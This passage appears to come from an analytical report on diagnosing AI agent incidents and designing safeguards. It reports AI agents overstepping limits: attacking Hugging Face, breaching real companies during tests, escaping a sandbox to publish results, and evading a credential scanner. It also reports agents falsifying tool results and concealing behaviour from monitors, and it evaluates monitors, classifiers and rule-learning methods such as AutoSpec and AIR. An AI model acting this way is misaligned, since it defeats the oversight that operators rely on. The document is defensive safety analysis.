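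Five diagnoses survive, and they support different changes.

| Diagnosis | Rule change that it supports |
|---|---|
| A flaw in one shared service | Fix the flaw, and limit what an agent could reach through that service if it failed again |
| Tasks with no legitimate solution | Screen the tasks, and let an agent report one as impossible without losing by it |
| A thin prompt and a research harness | Keep the production prompt and checks in evaluations, except those that the test has to remove |
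| Training that rewarded out-of-bounds methods | Find and repair those training tasks, and set a level of misbehaviour at which training stops |
| Staff who saw the signs and let the run go on | Write down in advance which signals stop a run and who decides |

OpenAI has adopted a version of the last rule. It expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

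### What the reasoning record can prove

METR had the agents' raw reasoning, in which one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the transcripts it sampled on this question, METR found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of its task. The agents therefore probably didn't cross the boundary out of ignorance, and a rule that only restates the boundary would probably do little to stop them.

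But the production prompt, which encourages agents to stay within bounds, was part of the change that cut the behaviour a hundredfold. An agent can apparently state a limit correctly and still give it little weight. Its reasoning shows that it knew the limit, but only a rerun with a firmer instruction can show whether it would act differently.

The record also doesn't prove that the reason an agent gives is the one that produced its action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites research showing that written reasoning does not always match the process behind a model's output. It also cites evidence that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. A thought's absence from the record is therefore weak evidence that the agent didn't have it. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so. Their failure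 to alert anyone is well supported because the record shows what they did. But the count includes only agents that put the idea into words, so it may be too low.

An investigator can test an agent's stated reason for its behavior by removing that reason. For example, if agents say they are attacking because a grader will read their transcripts, the investigator can run new agents in a closed copy of the environment and tell them that no grader will read theirs. If the new agents still attack, the stated reason was at most part of the cause.

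The record may also be false. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, about 7%, contained tool results that agents had falsified. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding of altered results in transcripts OpenAI had supplied, unless the two are referring to different logs. Until someone explains the discrepancy, investigators should check any tool result their diagnosis depends on against a log the agent could not access.

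### Having a model find the fault

Many of those transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than a few people could read in six days. Researchers have tried to automate this work, a task they call failure attribution. A model receives the trace of a failed task and identifies the agent responsible and the step where the decisive mistake occurred, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

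Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested several methods for identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. They used failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, in which people had marked the correct answers. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the step. The models used are now well out of date, and newer ones may do better. The logs also covered ordinary task failures, where the agent at fault had no reason to disguise what it had done.

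More recently, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. The analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits and ran to well over a thousand pages. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data in an early draft of a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents often sided with the agent they were reading about, and one did not state explicitly that a change submitted under a misleading description was malicious. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which at most six were genuine.

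GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but was not confident that METR would have noticed a lie. It would be prudent to have a model from a different developer read at least a sample of the same transcripts.

METR also judged that it could not have done its investigation in the time available without this help. Automatic attribution is useful for producing leads. If a model identifies step 412 as the mistake, an investigator can rerun the agent from that step many times, with and without correcting the action, and see whether the outcome changes. This takes far less work than reading everything, and the investigator does not have to trust the model's explanation.

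### The Anthropic breaches

An easy explanation for the breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July is the operator's mistake. Anthropic had set the models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) traces the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

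In July, Anthropic found three incidents among its 141,006 runs. According to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes from the disclosure, they involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. That is about one run in 23,500, but this figure doesn't measure how often the models attack real systems when they have the chance, because most of the runs may never have come near a real system.

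To guard against this mistake, the harness should try to reach the internet from inside the test machine before each run, and not start the run if the connection succeeds. The prompt should then include only assurances that this check has confirmed.

The framework helps to distinguish the three models' responses to the same kind of mistake. The internal research model stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 made an error of decision when it knowingly carried on against a real system. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. Claude Mythos 5 made an error of understanding when it reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation.

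An accurate prompt might well have corrected Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 had already worked out what such a prompt would have said, so for that model the diagnosis supports a change in training, or a runtime check that ends the session when the agent contacts an address outside the exercise. Safety training alone was not sufficient. Anthropic states that all three models had been through their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its public models.

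As Anthropic points out, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its tests. The model still took unauthorised actions, which a misconfigured network cannot explain. The tasks differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is strong evidence against treating the operator's mistake as the whole cause. A company that only repaired its networks would be unprepared the first time it deliberately gave such an agent internet access.

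A better test would put all three models through the same exercises in a closed replica. Half the runs would use a prompt that calls the target a simulation, and half would use one that calls it real. If the prompt calling it real stopped Mythos 5 but not Opus 4.7, that would support the two diagnoses above. The replica would have to be convincing, since a model that detects signs of a test may behave well only for that reason.

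## Choosing which safeguard to change

Confirming the cause narrows the choice of repair but does not settle it. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, knowingly attacked a real system, and Anthropic could respond by retraining the model, adding a runtime check or taking the test machine off the network. These repairs differ in how long they take to introduce, how often they fail and what kinds of legitimate work they obstruct.

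An operator can choose among seven kinds of change, and the questions below match each to a cause.

1. Does the agent need this access for its work? If not, remove it. An agent that invents example tasks has no need to submit forms to a police department.
2. Can a program recognise the dangerous action from the call and the state of the system? Then add a runtime check, for example one that looks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it.
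3. Does safety depend on something only a person knows, such as whether a colleague still needs a running job? Then require approval for that action and for few others.
4. Does the danger only become visible over several actions? Then extend a monitor, and give it the power to pause the agent.
5. Did the agent have false, missing or contradictory information? Then correct the instructions.
6. Did the agent know the limit and cross it anyway? Then the developer should retrain it, and the operator should keep an enforced safeguard in place whether or not the training seems to work.
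7. Did a person see the signs and let the agent continue? Then change the human procedure.

An operator should answer all seven, because most near misses have several causes. It usually makes sense to pair a change that limits damage now with one that addresses why the agent acted as it did. In the case of the stuck processes, the operator could run the agent under its own account, so it has no permission to kill anyone else's processes, and then add the narrower tool suggested earlier.

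| Change | Reliability | Speed of introduction | Cost to useful work | Reach beyond the observed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove access | High, if no other route gives the same access | Minutes for a credential, months for a shared research system | High where tasks need the access | Wide, whatever the agent's reason |
| Require approval | Low when requests are frequent | Minutes | Frequent interruptions | Only actions that trigger a request |
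| Add a runtime check | Good on clear dangers, weaker on what the user agreed to | Days to weeks | Low if false positives are rare | Similar actions |
| Extend a monitor | Moderate, and may come too late | Weeks | Computing costs and false alarms | Wide, including sequences nobody listed |
| Correct the instructions | Low without enforcement | Minutes | Very low | Situations the wording covers |
| Retrain | Uncertain and hard to verify | Weeks to months | Possible overcaution | Potentially every task the model does |
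| Change a human procedure | Depends on staff following it | Days | Some delay | Any event that staff recognise |

These ratings are rough judgments and assume that the operator controls the layer being rated. A company that rents its model usually cannot retrain it.

### Comparing the changes

Human approval has done badly as a safeguard in testing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

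The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But the study also found that refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests frequency is part of the problem. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People seem to review properly when an agent asks them rarely and about something worth reading.

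Most permission requests fail that test. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent needed permission to leave its sandbox for 720 of them, and an automatic reviewer denied seven of those requests. A human in the reviewer's place would have faced about 100 requests for each one worth refusing, and would have reached the fiftieth request after about 700 actions. Trębacz and colleagues add that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits, or write rules that allow almost anything. A strict safeguard can therefore make an agent less safe if its users can turn it off.

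Runtime checks interrupt people less, but they miss some dangerous actions and block some harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier works in two stages, and the stricter first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, using only the strict stage would stop one more of them and block about 800 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile for commands that can delete a production database, but not for most other work.

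In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. An operator who finds the same cause should stop tuning the classifier and either require explicit approval for the few actions concerned or remove the agent's permission to take them.

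Operators should also measure the miss rate on their own tasks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes second-hand an outside stress test in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 (81%) actions that exceeded the agent's authority. The test used different scenarios from Anthropic's, so this figure and Anthropic's can both be right.

Removing access is more dependable, but it can be expensive. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters until it had assessed each workload. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research. Operators can also easily remove less access than they think. *Ajar* (2026) presents a tool that takes an ordinary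 task, generates calls that the task does not need, such as reading the wrong file or changing more of a payment than the user asked, and counts how many a defence allows. In tests of five defences, the amount of unneeded access that remained could not be inferred from the share of tasks completed or the share of attacks that succeeded, so operators have to measure it separately.

A monitor doesn't change what the agent can access, but it uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded system adds 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. Sometimes an existing monitor only has to cover more sessions. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its misalignment monitors had not been active in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. When it replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox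 and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of that result.

Instructions are the easiest safeguard to change, so operators tend to rely on them too much. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls an instruction in a project file a preference, and says that users can unset even permission rules and sandboxes; only a policy managed by their organisation is beyond their control. An instruction can still have a large effect, as OpenAI's comparison of its research and production prompts suggests, but an operator who relies on one should have another safeguard in case it fails.

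### OpenAI's long-running model

The stuck processes came from the best documented cycle of failure and repair. OpenAI had trained a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods, and in May 2026 it announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Staff then used the model internally, with limited access and under monitoring. It misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured. It often kept trying when it hit the limits of a sandbox, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user.

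In one evaluation, the agent worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions require participants to submit results to a public code repository. The agent followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and submitted its method to the repository. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

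In another case, the agent noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained a credential. The agent then found a way around the scanner, and openly stated in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was trying to avoid the scanner.

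OpenAI paused internal access to the model after incidents like these.

#### Why checks on single actions were not enough

*SafetyDrift* (2026) gives a precise definition of the problem, which it calls safety drift. *SafetyDrift* (2026) represents a trace as a series of actions a₁, a₂, …, a_T and their results. Safety drift occurs when

safe(a_t | context_t) = true for every step t,

but the trace as a whole violates a safety property. For example, an agent may read an internal document that contains credentials, which is acceptable, and then send an email, which is also acceptable. Together they may leak the credentials. No threshold on the single steps can fix this, because a strict one would also block everyone who reads documents and sends email for good reasons.

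A check on single actions also misses their context. In the scanner case, the scanner had no record that the agent had just been refused, and it did not read the agent's explanation. Anyone reading the whole trace would have seen both the refusal and the explanation.

A designer has to decide separately how much of the trace a safeguard reads and how often it gives a verdict. Anthropic's classifier gives a verdict on each action before it runs, but also reads the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead to a bad decision. OpenAI's monitors read the agent's reasoning, which can reveal a purpose that the actions alone do not. The two designs miss different problems and are more useful together.

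A monitor that reads everything may reach its verdict too late. *PASTABench* (2026), a set of 1,139 test traces, marks the turn in each trace where the first sign of risk appears and the turn after which the harm is irreversible. An alert is useful only if it leads to a pause between those two points. According to *StepSafe* (2026), existing monitors learn whether an action is unsafe but not when to step in, because their training data does not mark these moments.

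OpenAI's published targets suggest how long that window must be. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for internal coding and the most advanced training runs. It aims to raise an alert within another 30 minutes, and staff then have half an hour to rule out a false alarm. In the worst case, the total is an hour and a half, longer than the agent needed to get out of its sandbox and publish. Real responses can be much faster. In September, OpenAI's monitors detected another escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

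An agent can publish a file or delete a database in a single action, and a monitor that reads the trace afterwards cannot undo it. The operator needs a safeguard that blocks such an action before it runs, and can use the monitor for harm that builds up over hours.

#### Four changes and a return to service

OpenAI made four changes before it restored access.

It turned the observed failures into evaluations designed to resemble real sessions in content and length. It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, and in particular to retain its instructions over long sessions. It also built the whole-trace monitor described earlier and gave users a clearer view of the agent's actions and each intervention by the monitor.

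The changes fit some causes better than others. Training a model to remember instructions helps if it has lost track of them, which may have happened in the speedrun. It would do little in the scanner case, where the agent had just run into the limit and wrote that it was getting around it. The monitor is the relevant change for that case. None of the four changes resolves the conflict between the two sets of instructions in the speedrun. OpenAI does not say whether it fixed the weakness in the sandbox, though it presumably did.

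OpenAI then ran the replay described earlier in a small set of reconstructed environments. Besides the stuck processes, OpenAI gives two examples of the low-severity actions that the new safeguards missed. In one, the agent started a second coding agent with its protections switched off, which the task did not require. In the other, the agent found that a resource had disappeared and began logging into other machines, including some that belonged to its owner. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines.

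"Low" is a doubtful grade for starting an unprotected agent, because an agent that can start one can get around every rule that applies only to itself.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported in July that there had been no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative and was still tuning them to interrupt less.

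The account leaves out most of the numbers an outsider would need to judge the repair. OpenAI did not publish how often the model misbehaved before or after, how many environments it replayed, what share of misaligned actions the safeguards caught, or how many false alarms they raised. It also reported no independent check. If the "small set" was 20 environments and the safeguards missed nothing serious in any of them, they could still miss something serious in as many as 14% of such environments. The environments also came from known failures, so success in them shows that the repair covered those cases but is weak evidence that it covers others. And because OpenAI made all four changes before restoring access, nobody can tell which of them helped most.

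### The objection to patching

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his Substack, thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but argued that the repair did not fix the main problem. He thinks the model circumvents limits because it puts finishing the task above its instructions and the user's obvious wishes, and he doubts that forgetting instructions was the real fault. He had hoped to hear that the model now rarely attempts such actions, but OpenAI reported only that its safeguards catch more of them. He warns that a more capable model will find routes that nobody anticipated, and that repeated patching may teach it to hide what it does. He writes that developers who only patch are "sitting on a time bomb", while those who use each failure to find the underlying problem can make progress.

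Reducing attempts and catching more of them can produce the same result for a while, so the difference is easy to miss. If agents make A attempts and the safeguards catch a share c of them, A(1 − c) get through. Suppose 10,000 sessions contain 100 attempts and the safeguards catch 60%, so 40 get through. A better monitor that catches 95% reduces this to 5. Retraining that cuts the attempts to 10, with the original monitor, reduces it to 4. If the agents then start using a new method that either monitor catches only 20% of the time, 80 of the 100 attempts get through with the better monitor, compared with 8 of the 10 with the retrained model.

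Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI's published evidence concerns c. The replay shows that A was not zero, since the model still pursued misaligned actions for the safeguards to catch. His objection is weaker if it extends to every patch. Some dangerous actions are honest mistakes, such as when an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, and clearer labels may be enough to prevent them. An operator who rents a model cannot change its tendencies, so the sensible response to the objection is to give the agent less access and rely less on catching what it does wrong.

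Some safeguard changes are more likely than others to teach a model to hide its behaviour. Blocking an action does not alter the model, although the agent can learn within a session what a check lets through. Anthropic limits this in auto mode by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Mowshowitz would lock such a model out permanently. The risk is greater when a developer uses the monitor's verdicts in training or keeps adjusting a model until one version passes. Research shows that training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal its behaviour, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI therefore recommends keeping the model's reasoning hidden from automated graders.

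OpenAI's account contains an answer to the main objection, though the company wrote it before Mowshowitz responded. OpenAI found that when a model improved on the evaluations derived from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in production. If so, the training changed the model's behavior beyond the cases it was built from. This is the right kind of evidence, but OpenAI reports it in one sentence without figures. The company also presumably measured safety in production with its own monitors, in which case a model that had learned to avoid them would look safer too.

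There is better evidence that repairs to a safeguard can carry over to new cases. Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic examples of synthetic attacks that had got past auto mode. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. The classifier was then tested on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This shows that c can improve beyond the observed cases, but not whether A can.

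Three measurements would do much to settle the dispute. The simplest is the number of attempts per thousand sessions before and after the repair, including attempts the safeguards stopped and using the same definition of an attempt throughout. To reliably detect a fall in attempts from 1% of sessions to 0.5%, a developer would need about 4,700 sessions before the repair and another 4,700 after it. That is a small number for OpenAI's internal coding agents but perhaps a large one for a model in limited use.

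Someone outside the company should also write tests for kinds of failure that the developer did not train the model on. If attempts fell by 90% on the familiar kinds but only 10% on the new ones, the model would mostly have learned the specific cases in its training, as Mowshowitz suspects. Similar falls on both would suggest that it had learned something more general, which would support OpenAI.

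Investigators could look for concealment by comparing sessions where the agent has reason to think it is being monitored with sessions where it does not. They could also compare its reasoning with the logs of the systems it acted on. If the agent stopped mentioning ways around the limits in its reasoning, but the logs showed that it crossed them as often as before, the training would have removed evidence of the behaviour from the reasoning without reducing the behaviour.

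OpenAI has reason to run such tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the company cannot yet explain some later failures and plans paired evaluations to separate misunderstanding from a tendency to evade monitoring. Outsiders may soon be able to check the answers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Their reports will be relevant to this dispute only if they include how often models make such attempts as well as how often the attempts are caught.

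## Writing a rule that covers more than the observed case

A near miss shows one action in one situation, and the next event will probably differ. The operator's new rule has to stop other actions that would do the same harm without blocking ordinary work that resembles them. In the Philadelphia case, the instructions listed several forbidden actions but not submitting forms. A new rule against sending tips to police departments would still allow false statements on every other form. A ban on all forms would stop the agent from using a search box, which is also a form. A better rule would forbid the agent from sending invented information to anyone outside the company, because that describes the harm rather than the page where it occurred.

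### Three rules for the stuck processes

The command that would have killed every process within the agent's permissions allows a fuller comparison. Suppose that a colleague's job has been running on the same machine for three days, and that the agent has permission to kill it. The operator considers three rules:

- Narrow: the agent may not issue that exact command.
- Broad: the agent may not kill any process.
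- Usable: the agent may kill only processes that its own session started.

To test draft rules, the operator lists the original action, three others that would do the same harm by different means, and four that look similar but do no harm.

| Action | Safe? | Narrow | Broad | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The observed command | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| The same sweep, with a signal that lets programs save first | No | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
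| Killing every search on the machine, including the colleague's | No | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| Restarting the machine | No | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Killing one stuck search that the session started | Yes | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Killing all the searches that the session started | Yes | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Stopping a test server that the session started | Yes | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
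| Killing a process that the user started yesterday and now wants gone | Yes | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |

Two measures summarise such a table. Precision (P) is the share of blocked actions that were unsafe, and recall (R) is the share of unsafe actions that the rule blocked. Researchers often combine them into a single score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only if both are high. The narrow rule has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, for an F1 of 0.40. The broad rule has a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.75, for an F1 of 0.55. The usable rule scores 0.75 on all three.

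The rule still misclassifies two actions. The operator could add a second rule against restarting a shared machine, and an exception for a process that the user has named. The rules would then classify all eight actions correctly, but this would be weak evidence that they work on new cases, because the operator made the changes after seeing the answers. They might well fail on a new variant, such as one where the agent suspends the colleague's job indefinitely without killing it.

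The usable rule works because it refers to who started a process. The command's text does not include that information, so a permission rule that matches text cannot express it. The harness has to keep its own list of the processes each session starts, because a lookup on the jammed machine might hang.

### Learning edits from labelled traces

An operator with dozens of rules and thousands of traces cannot try out every edit by hand. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that searches for edits. It starts from rules that experts have written in AgentSpec, a language for runtime rules. An AgentSpec rule names the event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. AutoSpec edits the conditions but not the trigger.

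Each condition is a predicate, a yes/no question that a program can answer about one event in a trace. Does this code delete files? Is the robot near a stove? A rule combines predicates with "and" and "not":

r(e) = deletes_files(e) ∧ ¬is_temp_file(e)

This rule fires on any event e that deletes files other than temporary ones. AutoSpec classifies a whole trace as unsafe if any rule fires on any of its events. People also label whole traces as safe or unsafe, so they don't have to find the exact step that went wrong.

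The program then repeats a cycle:

1. It runs the current rules over the labelled traces and collects the mistakes.
2. It works out the direction of the repair. A false positive means that the rule is too broad and needs tightening. A false negative means that the rule is too narrow and needs broadening.
3. It looks for predicates that separate the unsafe traces it missed from the safe ones it wrongly flagged.
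4. It builds candidate edits from those predicates and scores each one on all the labelled traces.
5. It accepts the best candidate if the score rises, and otherwise stops.

"Tightening" can mislead here. A tightened rule covers fewer actions, so the agent may do more.

There are four possible edits, which the stuck processes can illustrate.

| Edit | Effect on the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | Tightens | "Kills a process" becomes "kills a process that another session started" |
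| Add an exception | Tightens | "...unless the user named the process" |
| Drop a condition | Broadens | "Kills everything without letting it save" becomes "kills everything" |
| Add a separate rule | Broadens | "Restarts a shared machine" |

Finding the right predicates in step 3 is the hard part. A library of 20 predicates allows 1,350 combinations of up to three, before counting exceptions or the choice of edit. AutoSpec uses inductive logic programming, a method that derives logical rules from examples. It searches for the shortest combination of predicates that is true of every missed unsafe trace and of none of the wrongly flagged safe ones. A shorter combination is less likely to depend on an accidental feature of a few traces.

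In step 5, AutoSpec ranks candidates by F1, breaking ties by precision, then by the number of mistakes left, then by the number of rules. F1 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is wrong for irreversible actions. Suppose one rule catches 95 of 100 unsafe actions with 20 false alarms, and another catches 90 with 5 false alarms. AutoSpec would choose the second, with an F1 of 0.92 against 0.88. If the unsafe actions delete production databases, most operators would accept 15 more false alarms to prevent five more deletions. Operators should change the score before using the method for irreversible actions.

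#### The network-call example

Ma and colleagues illustrate the cycle with 10 unsafe traces, 15 safe ones and a single rule that flags every network call. In the first round, the rule wrongly flags nine safe scripts that use a package manager, a program that downloads software libraries. The predicate is_pkg_mgr distinguishes these scripts, so AutoSpec adds it as an exception, which raises precision to 0.75.

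In the second round, AutoSpec deals with an unsafe script that sends credentials to an outside server. The rule missed it because the script reached the network through another program, and the predicate for network calls was never true. Two other predicates were true, one for reading credentials and one for contacting an external host. AutoSpec adds them as a separate branch and stops:

r(e) = (net_call(e) ∧ ¬is_pkg_mgr(e)) ∨ (reads_cred(e) ∧ ext_host(e))

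The paper is inconsistent about how the new branch works. It requires all the predicates in a branch to be true of the same event, but describes the script as reading the credentials at one step and contacting the host at another. If the requirement holds, the branch would not fire on the script that prompted it. AutoSpec permits predicates that cover history, such as "this session has already read credentials", so an operator can avoid the problem by using one. It would also help with safety drift, where every step looks acceptable by itself.

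The exception for package managers is also worth re-examining. Depending on the predicate's definition, the exception might have let through the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published. This would not have lowered the score, because none of the 25 traces contains such an action.

#### Results on new tasks

The main experiments used 191 traces of agents running code and 100 of simulated household robots. On code, the expert rule had a precision of 0.544 and a recall of 0.974, so it caught nearly all the unsafe cases but also blocked a lot of safe work. The evolved rule reached a precision of 0.960 and a recall of 1.000. The expert rule for robots had perfect precision but a recall of only 0.327, so it blocked no safe work but missed most of the unsafe cases. Its evolved version reached a precision of 0.925 and a recall of 0.942.

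These figures probably overstate the method's performance. The paper describes them as results on held-out traces, meaning traces that AutoSpec did not learn from, but the robot results count all 52 unsafe traces in the data set. The code results have a smaller discrepancy. The other methods' results imply 38 unsafe traces, and with that number the evolved rule's two false alarms would give a precision of 0.95, not 0.960.

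In a separate, more informative test, Ma and colleagues evolved rules on 70% of the tasks and tried them on the other 30%. On the new tasks, F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots, compared with 0.973 and 0.889 on the tasks used for learning. The small drop suggests that the rules cover more than the cases they were learned from.

However, the test sets were small. For code, the published precision of 1.000 and recall of 0.917 fit a rule that caught 22 of 24 unsafe traces. With so few unsafe traces, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 1% to 27%. For robots, a precision of 0.800 and a recall of 0.889 on 30 traces most plausibly mean that the rule caught 16 of 18 unsafe traces and blocked 4 of 12 safe ones, a higher rate of wrongful refusal than most people would accept.

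The data were also artificial. The unsafe code traces came from a benchmark, and a model generated the safe ones with instructions to mirror the unsafe categories but avoid triggering security predicates. The mirroring makes the test harder, but avoiding the predicates makes it easier, because the rules use those predicates to tell safe traces from unsafe ones. Code traces averaged only 1.4 events, so the results provide little evidence about agents that work for hours.

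Learning can make a rule worse. When Ma and colleagues replaced inductive logic programming with a simpler ranking of predicates, F1 on held-out code traces fell to 0.480, below the 0.698 of the expert rule they had started from. The edits had raised the score on the traces used for learning, so an operator who checked only those traces would have replaced the expert rule with a worse one.

AutoSpec's main advantage over a classifier is that people can read and correct its rules. Ten practitioners rated the rules 4.83 out of 5 for how easy they were to improve, compared with 2.73 for a language model that classified the same traces.

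But a rule can use only the predicates that someone has supplied. If the library contains "kills a process" and "gives no chance to save", but not "this session started the process", AutoSpec can produce the narrow or the broad rule for the stuck processes but not the usable one. Ma and colleagues suggest treating the mistakes that remain at the end as a sign of where the library needs a new predicate. Someone then has to identify the missing fact and make the harness record it.

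### Letting the agent write the rule

AutoSpec depends on people to label traces and write predicates. *AIR* (Agent Incident Response; Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) leaves more of the work to the agent. It starts with detection rules in ordinary language. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers it, the incident it covers and what to do about that incident.

After each tool use, the agent checks the relevant descriptions against the current state of its environment. If one fits, the agent contains the damage, restores a safe state where possible and abandons the task. It then writes a rule to block the same kind of action. From then on, it checks its plans against the blocking rules before acting.

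In one example, an agent preparing a report on a computer's configuration copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. It deletes the copy, checks that no other sensitive files remain exposed, and writes a rule that blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders. The rule usefully covers far more than the one file, but it also blocks copying harmless files from the same directories, such as lists of time zones, so it is somewhat too broad.

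Xiao and colleagues tried detection rules that people had written and others that GPT-5 had written from a few examples. In both cases the agent wrote the blocking rules itself. The table gives each result as a share of all the incidents that occurred. (The paper reports some of the figures as shares of detected incidents only, so they look higher there.)

| Agent | Detected, hand-written rules | Detected, model-written rules | Same incident later blocked, hand-written | Same incident later blocked, model-written |
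|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96% | 85% | 94% | 91% |
| Simulated household robot | 100% | 96% | 97% | 87% |
| Browser | 94% | 89% | 91% | 80% |

The model-written rules did worse throughout, most clearly for the browser agent, although that result rests on fewer than 50 incidents. Xiao and colleagues found that some rules were too specific and others too abstract. A rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave missed other dangerous objects. Another rule, that a microwave may cause a fire, gave no clear way to recognise the danger and led to more false alarms. The model also proposed impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. The paper concludes that people need to check and correct such rules.

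The last two columns measure only whether a blocking rule prevented the same incident in later runs, which is how Xiao and colleagues defined success. Even the narrow rule for the stuck processes would count as a complete success under that definition.

Another experiment comes closer to testing the scope of the rules. The researchers ran the same sample of risky tasks three times and let the agent add or refine rules after each round. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for code, from 67 to 5 to 2 for the robot and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the browser. The code agent finished with only nine blocking rules, so each must have covered several incidents. But every round used the same tasks, so the experiment didn't test the rules on new ones. Because all the tasks were risky, it also didn't test whether the rules blocked safe tasks, and a rule that blocked everything would have reached zero incidents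 sooner.

The only check on that possibility is a separate test with safe tasks, in which the system raised no false alarms in 50 robot tasks or 35 browser tasks. The robot tasks were well chosen because each closely resembled a dangerous one, such as putting a potato in the microwave instead of a fork. Even so, no false alarms in 50 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to 6%. The browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks, and may have failed many of the others before reaching a step that could have raised an alarm. The test counted safe tasks that the system mistook for incidents, so it mainly measures the detection rules and gives little evidence of how much safe work the agent's own blocking rules would stop.

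Checking slows down even safe tasks, which took 1.44 times as long for the robot and 1.40 times as long for the browser agent. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a quick check first, so that the agent considers a description only when, for example, the code contains a deletion.

A more basic weakness is that the agent that caused the incident also judges it and writes the rule. That may work when the agent made an honest mistake, but it is a poor arrangement for an agent like Claude Opus 4.7, which knew it was attacking a real system and carried on. At the least, a different model should write the rule.

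### Who approves a learned rule

When a program or an agent proposes a rule, someone has to decide whether it takes effect. Two recent systems give opposite answers.

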